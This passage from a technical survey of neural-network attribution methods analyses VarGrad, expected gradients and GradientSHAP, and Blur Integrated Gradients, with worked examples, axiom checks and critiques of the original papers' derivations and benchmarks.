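In this example, almost all of squared SmoothGrad comes from the average gradient. For the rippled function x + 0.1 sin(50x) with σ = 0.05, most of it comes from the variance, which is about 12.5, while the squared average lies between 0.6 and 1.5. Photographs may be closer to the second case. On ResNet-50, Hooker and colleagues found that the mean gradient of many images appeared much smaller than the mean squared gradient, and that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad selected similar pixels. They also found that both methods did far better than a random ranking in their remove-and-retrain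 benchmark. If the mean gradient is zero, the two methods are identical.

### Why the gradient itself drops out

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, worked out how VarGrad relates to the ordinary gradient. Their starting point is the Taylor expansion of the gradient at a noisy copy:

gᵢ(x + ε) = gᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ εⱼ + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ εⱼ εₖ + …

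Here Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of F with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ, and Tᵢⱼₖ is a third derivative, both taken at x. The first term, gᵢ(x), is the same for every noisy copy. Adding a constant to a set of numbers does not change their variance, so this term drops out, and VarGrad depends only on second and higher derivatives. The noise components are independent with variance σ², which for small σ gives

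VGᵢ(x) ≈ σ² × Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

The term with j = i measures curvature, which is how a feature's slope changes as that feature changes. The other terms measure interactions, which are how that slope changes as other features change. In the two-feature example, only H₂₂ = 1 is nonzero, and feature 2 scores σ² because of its own curvature. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, only the interaction H₁₂ = 1 is nonzero, and both features score σ² at every input. It is therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether it comes from curvature or interactions. Doubling a small σ also quadruples the scores, so raw VarGrad values from runs with different σ are not comparable.

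Seo and colleagues derive a longer series under four assumptions:

- F has continuous derivatives up to order l + 2, for some even l, on a closed ball.
- The input and all its noisy copies lie inside that ball.
- The noise is Gaussian and independent for each feature.
- There are enough copies for sample averages to be close to their expected values.

They also bound the remainder, but the series omits some terms it should contain. If the gradient is x + x³ and the input is 0, the exact variance is σ² + 6σ⁴ + 15σ⁶, but the series gives σ² + 15σ⁶. The 6σ⁴ comes from the covariance of the first-order and third-order terms, which the proof omits. The small-noise formula above is still correct, and gᵢ(x) still drops out.

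The smoothness assumption causes more trouble in practice. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, unless a softmax or another curved function follows. Without one, the small-noise formula predicts a VarGrad of zero almost everywhere. Yet at the corner of the one-ReLU network, x = 1, half the noisy copies have a gradient of 1 and the other half have a gradient of 0, so VarGrad is 0.25 for any σ. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, but reply that networks can approximate any smooth function. This reply is incomplete because two functions can have nearly equal outputs and very different derivatives. For example, adding a small ripple to a line barely changes its values but can change its slope greatly.

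The approximation can also fail for a smooth function that changes too quickly. For the rippled function with σ = 0.05, the small-noise formula gives values from 0 to 156, depending on x, while the true variance stays near 12.5. With noise this large, VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies over the whole region the noise covers, which is hard to predict from the curvature at x.

Adding a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … to any model leaves VarGrad exactly the same, and proving this part of the result requires no Taylor series. The linear function adds the constant wᵢ to the gradient for feature i at every input, which doesn't change the gradient's variance. This holds for any σ, whether or not the model is smooth.

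Seo and colleagues apply the same expansion to SmoothGrad, and the resulting series is the expansion of Gaussian smoothing. For a wave of frequency ω, its terms are 1 − σ²ω²/2 + (σ²ω²/2)²/2 − …, which add up to the damping factor e^(−σ²ω²/2). They conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because the series contains the original gradient plus higher derivatives and no smoothing term. That does not follow, because these terms together produce the smoothing.

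They also conjecture that higher derivatives are connected to sensible explanations, since VarGrad's maps from Inception v3 looked clean and especially sparse. They could not test this by computing the series, because a 224 × 224 colour image has about 23 billion second derivatives. The sparseness may have a simpler cause, which is that variance is in squared units. A pixel whose gradient varies twice as much gets four times the score, and this increases the contrast of the map.

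### When variance is a guide to importance

Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable. A gradient that varies across the noisy copies cannot be zero at all of them, so a nonzero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere near the input. However, a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

The ranking is also sensible when all features act through one shared nonlinearity. Suppose F(x) = h(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) for some curved function h. The gradient for feature i is wᵢ times the slope of h, so

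VGᵢ(x) = wᵢ² × (variance of the slope of h across the noisy copies)

VarGrad then ranks features by the size of their weights, as the gradient does. For example, in a logistic regression with log-odds 3x₁ + x₂, the VarGrad scores of x₁ and x₂ for the predicted probability have a ratio of 9 to 1. For the log-odds, both scores are zero because the output is linear.

In deep image classifiers, a pixel's effect usually depends on the pixels around it, so few relevant pixels are likely to have a constant gradient. This makes VarGrad more plausible for images than for patient data in which, say, each year of age adds a fixed amount to a risk score.

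VarGrad can also find a feature that SmoothGrad misses because the input is at a local minimum or maximum. For x² at x = 0, SmoothGrad gives 0 and VarGrad gives 4σ².

The method does badly when the gradient varies for reasons that hardly affect the output. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂)

with σ = 0.05. Feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores about 12.5, although feature 2 can never change the output by more than 0.2. What VarGrad detects here is gradient noise, the very thing SmoothGrad was designed to remove. If the noise in a real network's gradients is an artefact, a VarGrad map may be largely a picture of that artefact.

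VarGrad is insensitive to linear effects when applied to the plain gradient, but not when applied to IG. Adebayo and colleagues define VarGrad for any attribution method, and Hooker and colleagues also applied it to IG. IG multiplies the averaged gradient by the feature's change from the baseline, and this change varies with the noise even when the gradient does not. In the two-feature example with a baseline of (0, 0), the IG scores of a noisy copy are 3(1 + ε₁) and 0.5(1 + ε₂)². Their variances are 0.09 and about 0.01, so feature 1 again ranks first.

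### Which axioms survive

VarGrad satisfies the dummy axiom and implementation invariance for the same reasons as SmoothGrad. The derivatives for an unused feature are all zero, so their variance is also zero. Networks that compute the same function have equal gradients and therefore equal variances.

VarGrad does not satisfy completeness because its formula does not include the change in output. In the two-feature example, the scores sum to 0.01 while the output rises by 3.5 from the baseline (0, 0). VarGrad is also not linear, since doubling a model's output doubles its gradients and quadruples their variance. Similarly, the VarGrad of an average of models can differ from the average of their VarGrads. For example, the functions x² and −x² each have a VarGrad of 4σ², but their average is the zero function, whose VarGrad is 0.

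VarGrad fails sensitivity(a) for any feature with a constant nonzero gradient. For f(x) = 3x, the output changes by 3 between x = 0 and x = 1, but VarGrad is 0. Squared SmoothGrad gives 9 here. It satisfies sensitivity(a) in general if the average is exact, because Gaussian noise has some chance of reaching any region where the derivative is nonzero, but a finite sample can miss that region.

VarGrad also loses the sign of the effect, since a variance is never negative. A model F and its opposite −F receive identical VarGrad scores, even though each feature affects their outputs in opposite directions. VarGrad therefore cannot estimate a smoothed model's gradient, although Sarpong and Commey describe both VarGrad and SmoothGrad that way. A user who needs the direction can take it from the SmoothGrad average of the same gradients, except where that average is close to zero.

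## GradientSHAP and expected gradients: averaging over many baselines

SmoothGrad and VarGrad average over noisy copies of the input and need no baseline. IG needs one, but for most data no single input clearly represents the absence of every feature. A black baseline, for example, gives black pixels a score of zero. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed expected gradients, which draws many baselines from the training data and averages the resulting IG scores. The SHAP and Captum libraries implement the same calculation as GradientSHAP, with the option of adding noise to the input.

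Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that averaging makes any single baseline less likely to dominate the attribution. Averaging also reduces the black-pixel problem, because a black pixel scores zero only against baselines that are black in the same place. Erion and colleagues illustrated the difference on Inception v4. The method can still miss some pixels. The corners of MNIST images are black in nearly every training example, so they score close to zero however the model uses them.

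In a linear model, expected gradients has a blind spot at each feature's mean over the baselines. If the output contains the term wᵢxᵢ, feature i scores wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and that mean, so a feature at its mean scores zero, however large its weight. IG gives the same scores if its baseline is the mean of those baselines, but the two methods differ for nonlinear models. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, with baselines −1 and 1 equally likely, IG from the mean baseline of 0 gives 4, while expected gradients gives 3 because the output is 1 at both baselines.

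### From two integrals to one average

Write IGᵢ(x, x′) for the IG score of feature i with baseline x′, and p(x′) for the density of the baselines. Expected gradients is

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

Inserting the IG formula puts one integral inside another:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα] p(x′) dx′

Each integral is an average. The inner one is the average over values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outer one is the average over random baselines. They therefore combine into a single expectation:

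EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

To estimate it, one draws a baseline and a value of α, computes the expression in brackets, and averages over many draws. Each draw takes one gradient call. Computing IG separately for 200 baselines, with 50 points on each path, would take 10,000 calls. With only 200 calls, IG could cover four baselines at 50 points each, while expected gradients covers 200 baselines with one random point on each path.

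Erion and colleagues needed this saving because they used attributions to train models as well as to explain them. Their training objective penalised unwanted patterns in the attributions, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. One draw per training example was enough, because the errors averaged out over many training steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty more than doubled the accuracy of a VGG16 classifier on very noisy images, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%.

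Explaining a single prediction takes more draws, because the errors can't cancel over later steps. On synthetic data with 60 features, Erion and colleagues compared the scores from smaller samples with those from all 1,000 available baselines. The scores had largely settled after 100 to 200 baselines. The number needed depends on how much the gradient varies, so it may be different for an image classifier.

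### An example with two baselines

Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) again, this time with two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0).

| Baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The sum is correct, since the output is 1 at the input and 0 at both baselines. But the two features get unequal scores, even though swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value in the input. The scores are unequal because feature 2 differs from the input in both baselines, while feature 1 differs in only one.

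This result is reasonable if these two baselines are the only reference cases, because the change in feature 2 then accounts for more of the difference from them. Adding (0, 1) as a third, equally likely baseline would make both scores 0.5 again.

### GradientSHAP in SHAP and Captum

Both libraries follow the same procedure for each draw:

1. Pick a baseline at random from a set of examples that the user supplies.
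2. If the user has asked for noise, add Gaussian noise to the input.
3. Pick α uniformly between 0 and 1, and find the point that lies this fraction of the way from the baseline to the input, including any noise.
4. Compute the gradient at that point.
5. Multiply each feature's derivative by its change from the baseline to the input, again including any noise.

The attribution is the average over all draws. Both libraries leave the noise off by default, which makes the procedure plain expected gradients. Sarpong and Commey also define GradientSHAP without noise. Turning the noise on adds SmoothGrad-style averaging without extra gradient calls, but the scores then sum to the average output on noisy inputs minus the average output at the baselines.

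SHAP's version, GradientExplainer, takes the baselines when the user creates the explainer and uses 200 draws by default. Captum's version, GradientShap, takes the baselines with each request and uses 5 draws by default. SHAP can also return the variance of its estimates, while Captum can return the completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the total they should reach.

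Five draws can be far too few. In the two-baseline example, a draw with baseline (0, 0) gives both features a score of α, and a draw with baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1) for every α. With 5 draws, the standard error is 0.18 for the sum of the scores and 0.14 for the score of feature 1, whose true value is 0.25. With 200 draws, these errors fall to 0.03 and 0.02.

In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, a paper on bank forecasts, Mei and Lin (2026) recommend fixing the random seed and checking the standard errors and the completeness error. These checks are useful but can miss a bad sample. With 5 draws, about 3% of runs in the example would pick the baseline (1, 0) every time. Such a run returns (0, 1) instead of (0.25, 0.75), yet its scores sum to exactly 1 and its estimated standard errors are zero. Repeating the calculation with many more draws is a better safeguard.

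### The link to Shapley values

SHAP values are Shapley values for a single prediction. Features switch from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when it switches, over all possible orders. With several baselines, the score is also averaged over the baselines.

Calculating SHAP values exactly takes up to 2ᵈ model evaluations for d features and one baseline, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features. GradientSHAP avoids this growth by moving all features gradually from the baseline to the input together, as IG does, instead of switching them one at a time. In economics, dividing a cost this way gives the Aumann–Shapley value. GradientSHAP's attributions approximate SHAP values, and the quality of the approximation depends on the model.

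For a linear model the two calculations agree exactly, since each feature's effect is its weight times its change regardless of what the other features do. They also agree if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, however curved, and for products such as x₁x₂. They can disagree when a feature has a curved effect and also interacts with another feature. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the scores are:

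| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IG | ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3 | ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = 2/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value gives each feature ½ because the output changes only when the second of the two features switches, and each feature is second in half the orders. If the model is nearly linear between the baselines and the input, GradientSHAP's attributions will be close to Shapley values, though a weaker condition would also suffice. Deep networks usually have both curvature and interactions, so their GradientSHAP attributions may not be close to Shapley values, despite the method's name.

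The features need to be independent for a different reason, which is that a feature's absence can be defined in two ways. Under the interventional definition, an absent feature takes its value from a random baseline, regardless of the values of the present features. Under the conditional definition, it takes values that are typical given the present features. Sarpong and Commey point out that these definitions agree only if the features are independent.

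Suppose F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, in data where x₂ always equals x₁ and both have mean 0. At the input (1, 1), expected gradients and interventional SHAP values are both (1, 0), because the model does not use feature 2. Conditional SHAP values are (0.5, 0.5), because knowing either feature alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1.

Researchers disagree about which definition is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional one for almost all uses because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional definition for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data.

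This last objection only partly applies to expected gradients. If two features are always equal in the data, they stay equal along a straight line between two real examples, but not when features are switched one at a time. But a straight line between two photographs still passes through unrealistic blends.

### Which axioms survive

Several of IG's axioms refer to a single baseline, but expected gradients averages over many. Lundstrom and colleagues restated those axioms for a random baseline and proved that expected gradients satisfies the new versions. Erion and colleagues' claim that expected gradients satisfies the same axioms as IG needs that qualification.

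| Axiom | Requirement when the baseline is random |
|---|---|
| Dummy, linearity, implementation invariance | As for a single baseline. |
| Completeness | The scores sum to F(x) minus the mean output over the baselines. |
| Sensitivity(a) | If the baselines differ from x only in feature i, and their mean output differs from F(x), then feature i scores non-zero. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping features i and j never changes F, xᵢ = xⱼ, and swapping the two features in every baseline leaves the distribution unchanged, then both score the same. |

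Lundstrom and colleagues add that changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores. They also prove that no feature gets a negative score if the output never falls as features move from any of the baselines towards the input.

Completeness holds exactly for the expectation, as Erion and colleagues acknowledge when they define the total using the average output over baselines. For a finite sample, it holds only on average over repeated runs. Permutation SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching features in a few random orders, does not have this weakness. Mei and Lin note that the credits along each order sum to the total change, so their average does too, even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

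The random-baseline form of sensitivity(a) is weaker than the original. For f(x) = x at x = 0, IG gives a score of 1 with baseline −1 and a score of −1 with baseline 1. The original axiom requires both scores to be non-zero. If the two baselines are equally likely, expected gradients averages the scores to 0, which the random-baseline form permits because the mean output over the baselines equals f(0). A zero from expected gradients can therefore mean that positive and negative effects have cancelled.

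The qualification matters most for symmetry. An IG score is symmetric only if the two features have equal values in the baseline, which is not true of the baseline (1, 0) in the example above. Erion and colleagues argue that expected gradients must preserve symmetry because it averages symmetric scores, but baselines drawn from data rarely meet this condition. The proof by Lundstrom and colleagues requires the whole baseline distribution to stay the same when the two features swap places, so (0, 1), for instance, must be as likely as (1, 0). Few pairs of columns in a real dataset meet this requirement exactly, so the guarantee seldom applies in practice.

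As with SmoothGrad, the dummy axiom holds exactly in every run despite the random sampling. Linearity and implementation invariance do too, if one uses the same draws for each model.

### Erion and colleagues' 18 benchmarks

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG, the raw gradient and random scores on synthetic data. The data had 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of the features. They trained on 900 examples and tested on 100.

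Their 18 metrics all hide features in an order determined by the attribution and record the effect. The metrics vary in three respects:

- They keep the highest-ranked features for longest, or remove them first.
- They rank features by positive effect, negative effect or absolute size.
- They replace a hidden feature with its mean, a resampled value or an imputed one.

The "keep positive" metric with mean values, for example, hides the features with the least positive scores first. Hiding features that lowered the output makes it rise, and the metric is the area under the resulting curve. A larger number is better in all 18 metrics.

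| Metric | Expected gradients | IG | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove positive, impute | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Keep absolute, impute | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, impute | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

Expected gradients had the best result on 17 of the 18 metrics, and IG was better by 0.001 on "keep absolute" with imputed values. Most of the margins over IG were small, such as 1.7% on "keep positive" with mean values. The largest was 7%, on "remove absolute" with imputed values. On a second dataset with independent features, expected gradients came first or tied for first on all 18 metrics.

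Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses. Coin tosses are independent, but these 18 metrics reuse the same data and many are close variants of one another, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The results still show a consistent advantage on this dataset.

The two methods can also differ only slightly on this task, because a model that has learned a linear label well is itself nearly linear, and for a linear model expected gradients equals IG from the mean input. The metrics may slightly favour expected gradients, because they replace a feature with its mean or a resampled value, which resembles the method's own comparison with typical data.

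The raw gradient did little better than random on the signed metrics, but much better on those that use absolute size. This is probably also because the task is nearly linear. A linear model's gradient is the same for every example, so it shows how strongly the output depends on a feature but not whether the feature's value in a given example raises or lowers the output. Expected gradients and IG both recover that information by multiplying the gradient by the feature's change from the baseline.

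### The baselines determine the question

Mei and Lin apply these methods to banks' forecasts of credit losses. When a bank reruns a forecast with new data and the result changes, its risk managers want to know how much of the change each input caused. The natural baseline is the inputs from the earlier run. If every draw uses that baseline, GradientSHAP estimates IG, and its scores sum to the change between the two forecasts.

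A bank could instead draw baselines from a range of plausible earlier runs to reflect uncertainty about the reference. The scores then sum to the difference between the new forecast and the average forecast over that range. Mei and Lin stress that this answers a different question from the one the risk managers asked.

Changing the baseline can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Suppose each percentage point of unemployment adds $20 million to the forecast loss, and the assumed rate rises from 5% in the earlier run to 6% in the new one. Unemployment scores +$20 million against the earlier run, but −$20 million against a set of scenarios in which the rate averages 7%. Both scores are correct, but only the positive one explains why the forecast loss rose from the earlier run.

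The same choice arises with any data. If a model rates a patient as high-risk, baselines drawn from all patients show what distinguishes that patient from the average, while baselines drawn only from low-risk patients show what distinguishes the patient from that group. Taking baselines from the training data by default removes the need to pick one reference input, but the user still has to decide which population is the right comparison. Mei and Lin advise banks to choose a baseline population with a clear economic meaning and to record it.

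Their application also shows a limit that GradientSHAP shares with IG. Risk models often sort continuous values such as loan balances into bands, so the output jumps at the edge of a band and is flat elsewhere. The derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the feature scores zero even if moving to another band changes the forecast. Completeness then fails, and taking more draws does not help. Other inputs, such as the version of a model's code, have no meaningful intermediate values. Mei and Lin suggest treating such inputs as players in an ordinary Shapley calculation and using gradients only for inputs that vary continuously.

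## Blur Integrated Gradients: a path from a blurred image to a sharp one

Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) follows a path that starts at a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it into the original. IG uses a straight path from a baseline to the input, and GradientSHAP keeps that path but varies the baseline. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, designed Blur IG for images and sound, where a single pixel or instant carries little information compared with edges, textures and frequencies.

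Blur IG uses a path meant to remove information without adding any. Attribution is based on the idea that the output falls because a feature has disappeared. If a step along the path also creates a feature, the output may change because the model has detected something new. For example, with a baseline of random noise, IG highlighted spots outside the object in the Blur IG paper's pictures of a starfish and a fur coat. Blur IG is also meant to spare the user from choosing a baseline.

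### The blur path and its integral

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which nearer pixels count for more. For an original image z, the blurred image is

L(x, y, t) = Σₘ Σₙ G(m, n, t) × z(x − m, y − n), with G(m, n, t) = e^(−(m² + n²)/(2t)) / (2πt)

Here t = σ² is the variance of the blur along each axis, and σ is its width in pixels. At t = 0 the image is sharp, and as t grows it approaches a single uniform colour. Blur IG is the path integral of the gradient with t as the parameter:

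BlurIG(x, y) = ∫ ∂F/∂L(x, y) × ∂L(x, y, t)/∂t dt, from t = t_max down to t = 0

Software approximates it with a sum over blur levels 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₛ = t_max:

BlurIG(x, y) ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂L(x, y) at tₖ × [L(x, y, tₖ₋₁) − L(x, y, tₖ)], for k = 1, …, s

Each term multiplies the gradient at a blurred image by how much the pixel changes when the image becomes one step sharper. As in IG, each term requires one gradient computation.

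Three details in the original paper can cause mistakes in an implementation. The parameter α, which the paper calls the variance, equals 2t, twice the variance along each axis. The printed exponent contains x² + y² instead of m² + n², which would give every pixel equal weight in the average. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024), a reproduction of several IG methods, repeats this error. The paper's sum also omits the minus sign that comes from integrating from large α to small, so implementing it as printed would reverse the sign of every score.

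The paper spaces the steps evenly in α, and therefore in variance, which leaves few steps for fine detail. With a maximum σ of 50 and 100 steps, each step covers 25 units of variance, so the last one jumps from σ = 5 to the sharp image. Even spacing in σ would put 10 steps in that range. Singhi and Kumari saw little change in the images along most of the path, then significant sharpening in roughly the last 10% of the steps.

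### Each step restores one range of detail

Suppose the image is a pattern of stripes, cos(ωx). Blurring multiplies its contrast by e^(−tω²/2), the same factor by which noise averaging damps a ripple in SmoothGrad. In this case, though, ω measures how finely the brightness varies across the picture. Differentiating e^(−tω²/2) cos(ωx) with respect to t multiplies it by −ω²/2, while differentiating it twice with respect to x multiplies it by −ω². The first result is half the second. Every image is a sum of stripe patterns at various angles, so the same relation holds for all images:

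∂L/∂t = ½ ∇²L, where ∇²L = ∂²L/∂x² + ∂²L/∂y²

This is the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads through a metal plate. Xu and colleagues write ¼ instead of ½ because their α is 2t.

Blurring and differentiating can be done in either order, so filtering the original image with ∇²G, the Laplacian of Gaussian, also gives ∇²L. This filter, a standard edge detector, multiplies a stripe pattern by −ω² e^(−tω²/2), which is close to zero for very coarse and very fine patterns. The response is strongest at ω = √2/σ, where one light and one dark stripe together span about 4.4σ pixels. The image therefore changes mainly through patterns about 27 pixels long at σ = 6, and 4 or 5 pixels long at σ = 1.

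Each term of the Blur IG sum combines the model's gradient, which shows where in the picture the output is sensitive, with the filtered image, which shows what detail is returning there. Xu and colleagues found that, for a picture of a jackfruit, the ImageNet classifier Inception-ResNet-v2 used the stem and overall shape at coarse scales and the spiky texture at fine scales.

The separation is approximate because the filter passes a broad range of patterns. The table shows the share of a pattern's contrast that returns in each of three stretches of the path.

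| Stripe length | Before σ = 6 | From σ = 6 to 3 | From σ = 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| 20 pixels | 17% | 47% | 36% |
| 60 pixels | 82% | 13% | 5% |

### Bridges, dogs and violins

Xu and colleagues used this property to study the scale at which a network recognises an object. Inception-ResNet-v2 accumulated most of its attribution between σ = 6 and σ = 3 for the class "steel arch bridge", and between σ = 3 and σ = 0 for "Maltese dog". Dogs and bridges fill a similar part of the frame in ImageNet, so size alone does not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network needs fine detail to tell one breed of dog from another.

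By completeness, the scores for the stretch from σ = 6 to σ = 3, summed over all pixels, equal the output at σ = 3 minus the output at σ = 6. Running the network on blurred copies of the image and recording its outputs would therefore give the same profile without attribution. Blur IG also shows where in the image the evidence at each scale is located.

The profile may also reflect the training data. A network trained mostly on sharp photographs may fail to identify the breed of a blurred dog because it has seen few blurred dogs, even if the image still contains enough information. The profile therefore shows the scales this network can use, which may cover a narrower range than the scales that contain useful information.

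For sound, Xu and colleagues blurred spectrograms, which show the pitches in a recording over time, and classified them with a modified ResNet-50. As they increased the blur on a violin recording, the prediction changed from violin to synthesizer and then to singing bowl. They took this as a sign that the path was natural, because synthesizers and singing bowls sound smoother than violins.

They also compared the scores for two labels that the model gave the same recording, "violin" and "music". They expected the scores to match because they assumed the model recognises music by recognising the violin. Instead, the upper half of the pitch range had a positive total for "violin" and the lower half a negative one, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. For "music", the signs were reversed. This is a useful finding about the model, but any method that scores individual points of the spectrogram, including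 IG, could in principle have revealed it, because pitch is a position in the spectrogram and not a level of blur.

### Why the blur is Gaussian

Many operations gradually remove detail from an image. Xu and colleagues justify choosing Gaussian blur with scale-space theory, which studies families of increasingly smoothed images. According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), researchers in Japan first stated the axioms of scale-space theory in 1959, and Western researchers rediscovered the theory two decades later.

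The central axiom, causality, requires that brightness not rise at a local maximum or fall at a local minimum as the blur increases. Gaussian blur satisfies this because it follows the diffusion equation. At a local maximum the second derivatives are zero or negative, so ∇²L cannot be positive and the pixel cannot become brighter. The argument for a minimum is the same with the signs reversed.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the axiom with the function x² + 1, whose minimum is 1. Blurring turns it into x² + 1 + σ², so the minimum rises, as causality requires. Fading to black multiplies the function by a number below 1, so the minimum falls towards 0 instead of rising. Mixing in random noise creates new maxima and minima. The objection to noise is serious, but the objection to black is weaker, because fading also makes the dip less visible. At half brightness the minimum has fallen from 1 to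 0.5, but its depth relative to the point x = 1 has also halved.

The theorem that selects the Gaussian adds three conditions to causality:

- Symmetry: the blur treats left and right, up and down, and the two axes alike.
- The semigroup property: two blurs in a row equal one blur whose variance is the sum of theirs. For example, σ = 3 followed by σ = 4 equals σ = 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.
- Continuity: the image changes smoothly with the blur level.

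Only Gaussian blur meets all four conditions among operations that replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its surroundings, using the same weights at every pixel.

That holds for continuous images. *Scale-Space for N-Dimensional Discrete Signals* (Lindeberg, 1994) shows that on a grid of pixels, the conditions lead to a discrete version of the diffusion equation and to slightly different weights. The usual shortcut of sampling the Gaussian at each pixel satisfies the conditions only approximately. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) found the shortcut very accurate when σ is above about 1 and poor at very fine scales, so any error affects only the last stretch of the Blur IG path.

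Causality also doesn't rule out all new features. In one dimension, Gaussian blur never increases the number of local maxima and minima, but in two dimensions it can. Lindeberg (1994) repeats a counterexample by Lifshitz and Pizer in *Scale-space for N-D discrete signals*. The image is like a landscape in which height is brightness. A narrow ridge slopes down from a high hill to the top of a lower one, so the lower top is not a local maximum. Blurring lowers the ridge faster than the broad hills, so the lower hill eventually becomes a local maximum that the sharp image lacked.

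A greater difficulty is that classifiers do not recognise objects by counting maxima. A blurred image can satisfy the axioms, including causality at every pixel, and the model can still detect a new object in it. On the blur path for pictures of lemons, Inception-ResNet-v2 most often predicted "ping-pong ball" just before "lemon".

### Are the intermediate images more natural?

Xu and colleagues tested this on 50 correctly classified images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For every image, they recorded the last wrong label the network gave along the path before the correct one. They reasoned that on a natural path this label should be a plausible alternative.

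They measured plausibility with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. The distance between two labels is the total number of steps from each up to their nearest common ancestor, so two breeds directly under "dog" are 2 steps apart. The mean distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. They state that Blur IG's mean was also lower than that of IG with a black baseline, but give no figure for the latter.

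They tested whether the true difference was greater than 0.25 steps. The test statistic was t = 1.674 (p ≈ 0.049), just above the threshold of 1.660. With the same standard error, a difference 0.003 steps smaller would have failed the test. The evidence that there is any difference at all is stronger. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, so a test against zero would have given t ≈ 2.9.

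Even so, the difference is only 6% of the distance, and a label more than 8 steps away is rarely a close relative of the correct one. Also, WordNet measures similarity of meaning, while blurring mostly preserves shape. On the IG path, the usual label before "lemon" was "jackfruit", which is closer to "lemon" in the tree than "ping-pong ball" is but looks less like a lemon. The test therefore modestly supports the claim that blurred images are more natural than noisy ones. It does not show that blurred images resemble real data, a problem that some later coarse-to-fine paths address.

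For an image of a container that the network classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG with a random baseline highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified similarly shaped and coloured containers without such a label as "water jug". This supports the Blur IG map because it checks the explanation against the network's behaviour rather than a person's expectations. It is a single example, though, and Blur IG did only slightly better than IG in tests that compare maps with boxes around the object.

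### A dark pixel that scores

Along IG's straight-line path, every pixel changes steadily from its baseline value to its final value, whereas along the blur path a pixel can brighten and then darken again.

In one example, a one-dimensional image is black except for one point with a total brightness of 1. Pixel x₁ is one unit from the point, and pixel x₂ is two units away. At blur σ, a pixel at distance d from the point has the value e^(−d²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

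| σ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.0003 |
| 0 (sharp) | 0 | 0 |

With unlimited blur, the light is spread so thinly that both pixels are black. As the image sharpens, light gathers around the point, and x₁ rises to 0.242 at σ = 1. As the image sharpens further, the light concentrates at the point, and x₁ falls back to 0.

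The score of x₁ adds up the gradient times each change. If the gradient is constant, the rise and fall cancel and the score is 0. If the gradient differs between the two stretches, some of the score remains. For the model F = x₁x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is larger on average while x₁ is rising than while it is falling. The integrals have an exact solution:

score of x₁ = 0.06/π ≈ 0.019, score of x₂ = −0.06/π ≈ −0.019

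Both pixels are black and the output is 0 at each end of the path. IG with a black baseline would give both pixels a score of 0. Blur IG gives them non-zero scores because the model responded to light that blurring spread into them partway along the path. A reader of the saliency map could easily mistake these scores for evidence that the darkness of x₁ raised the output and the darkness of x₂ lowered it.

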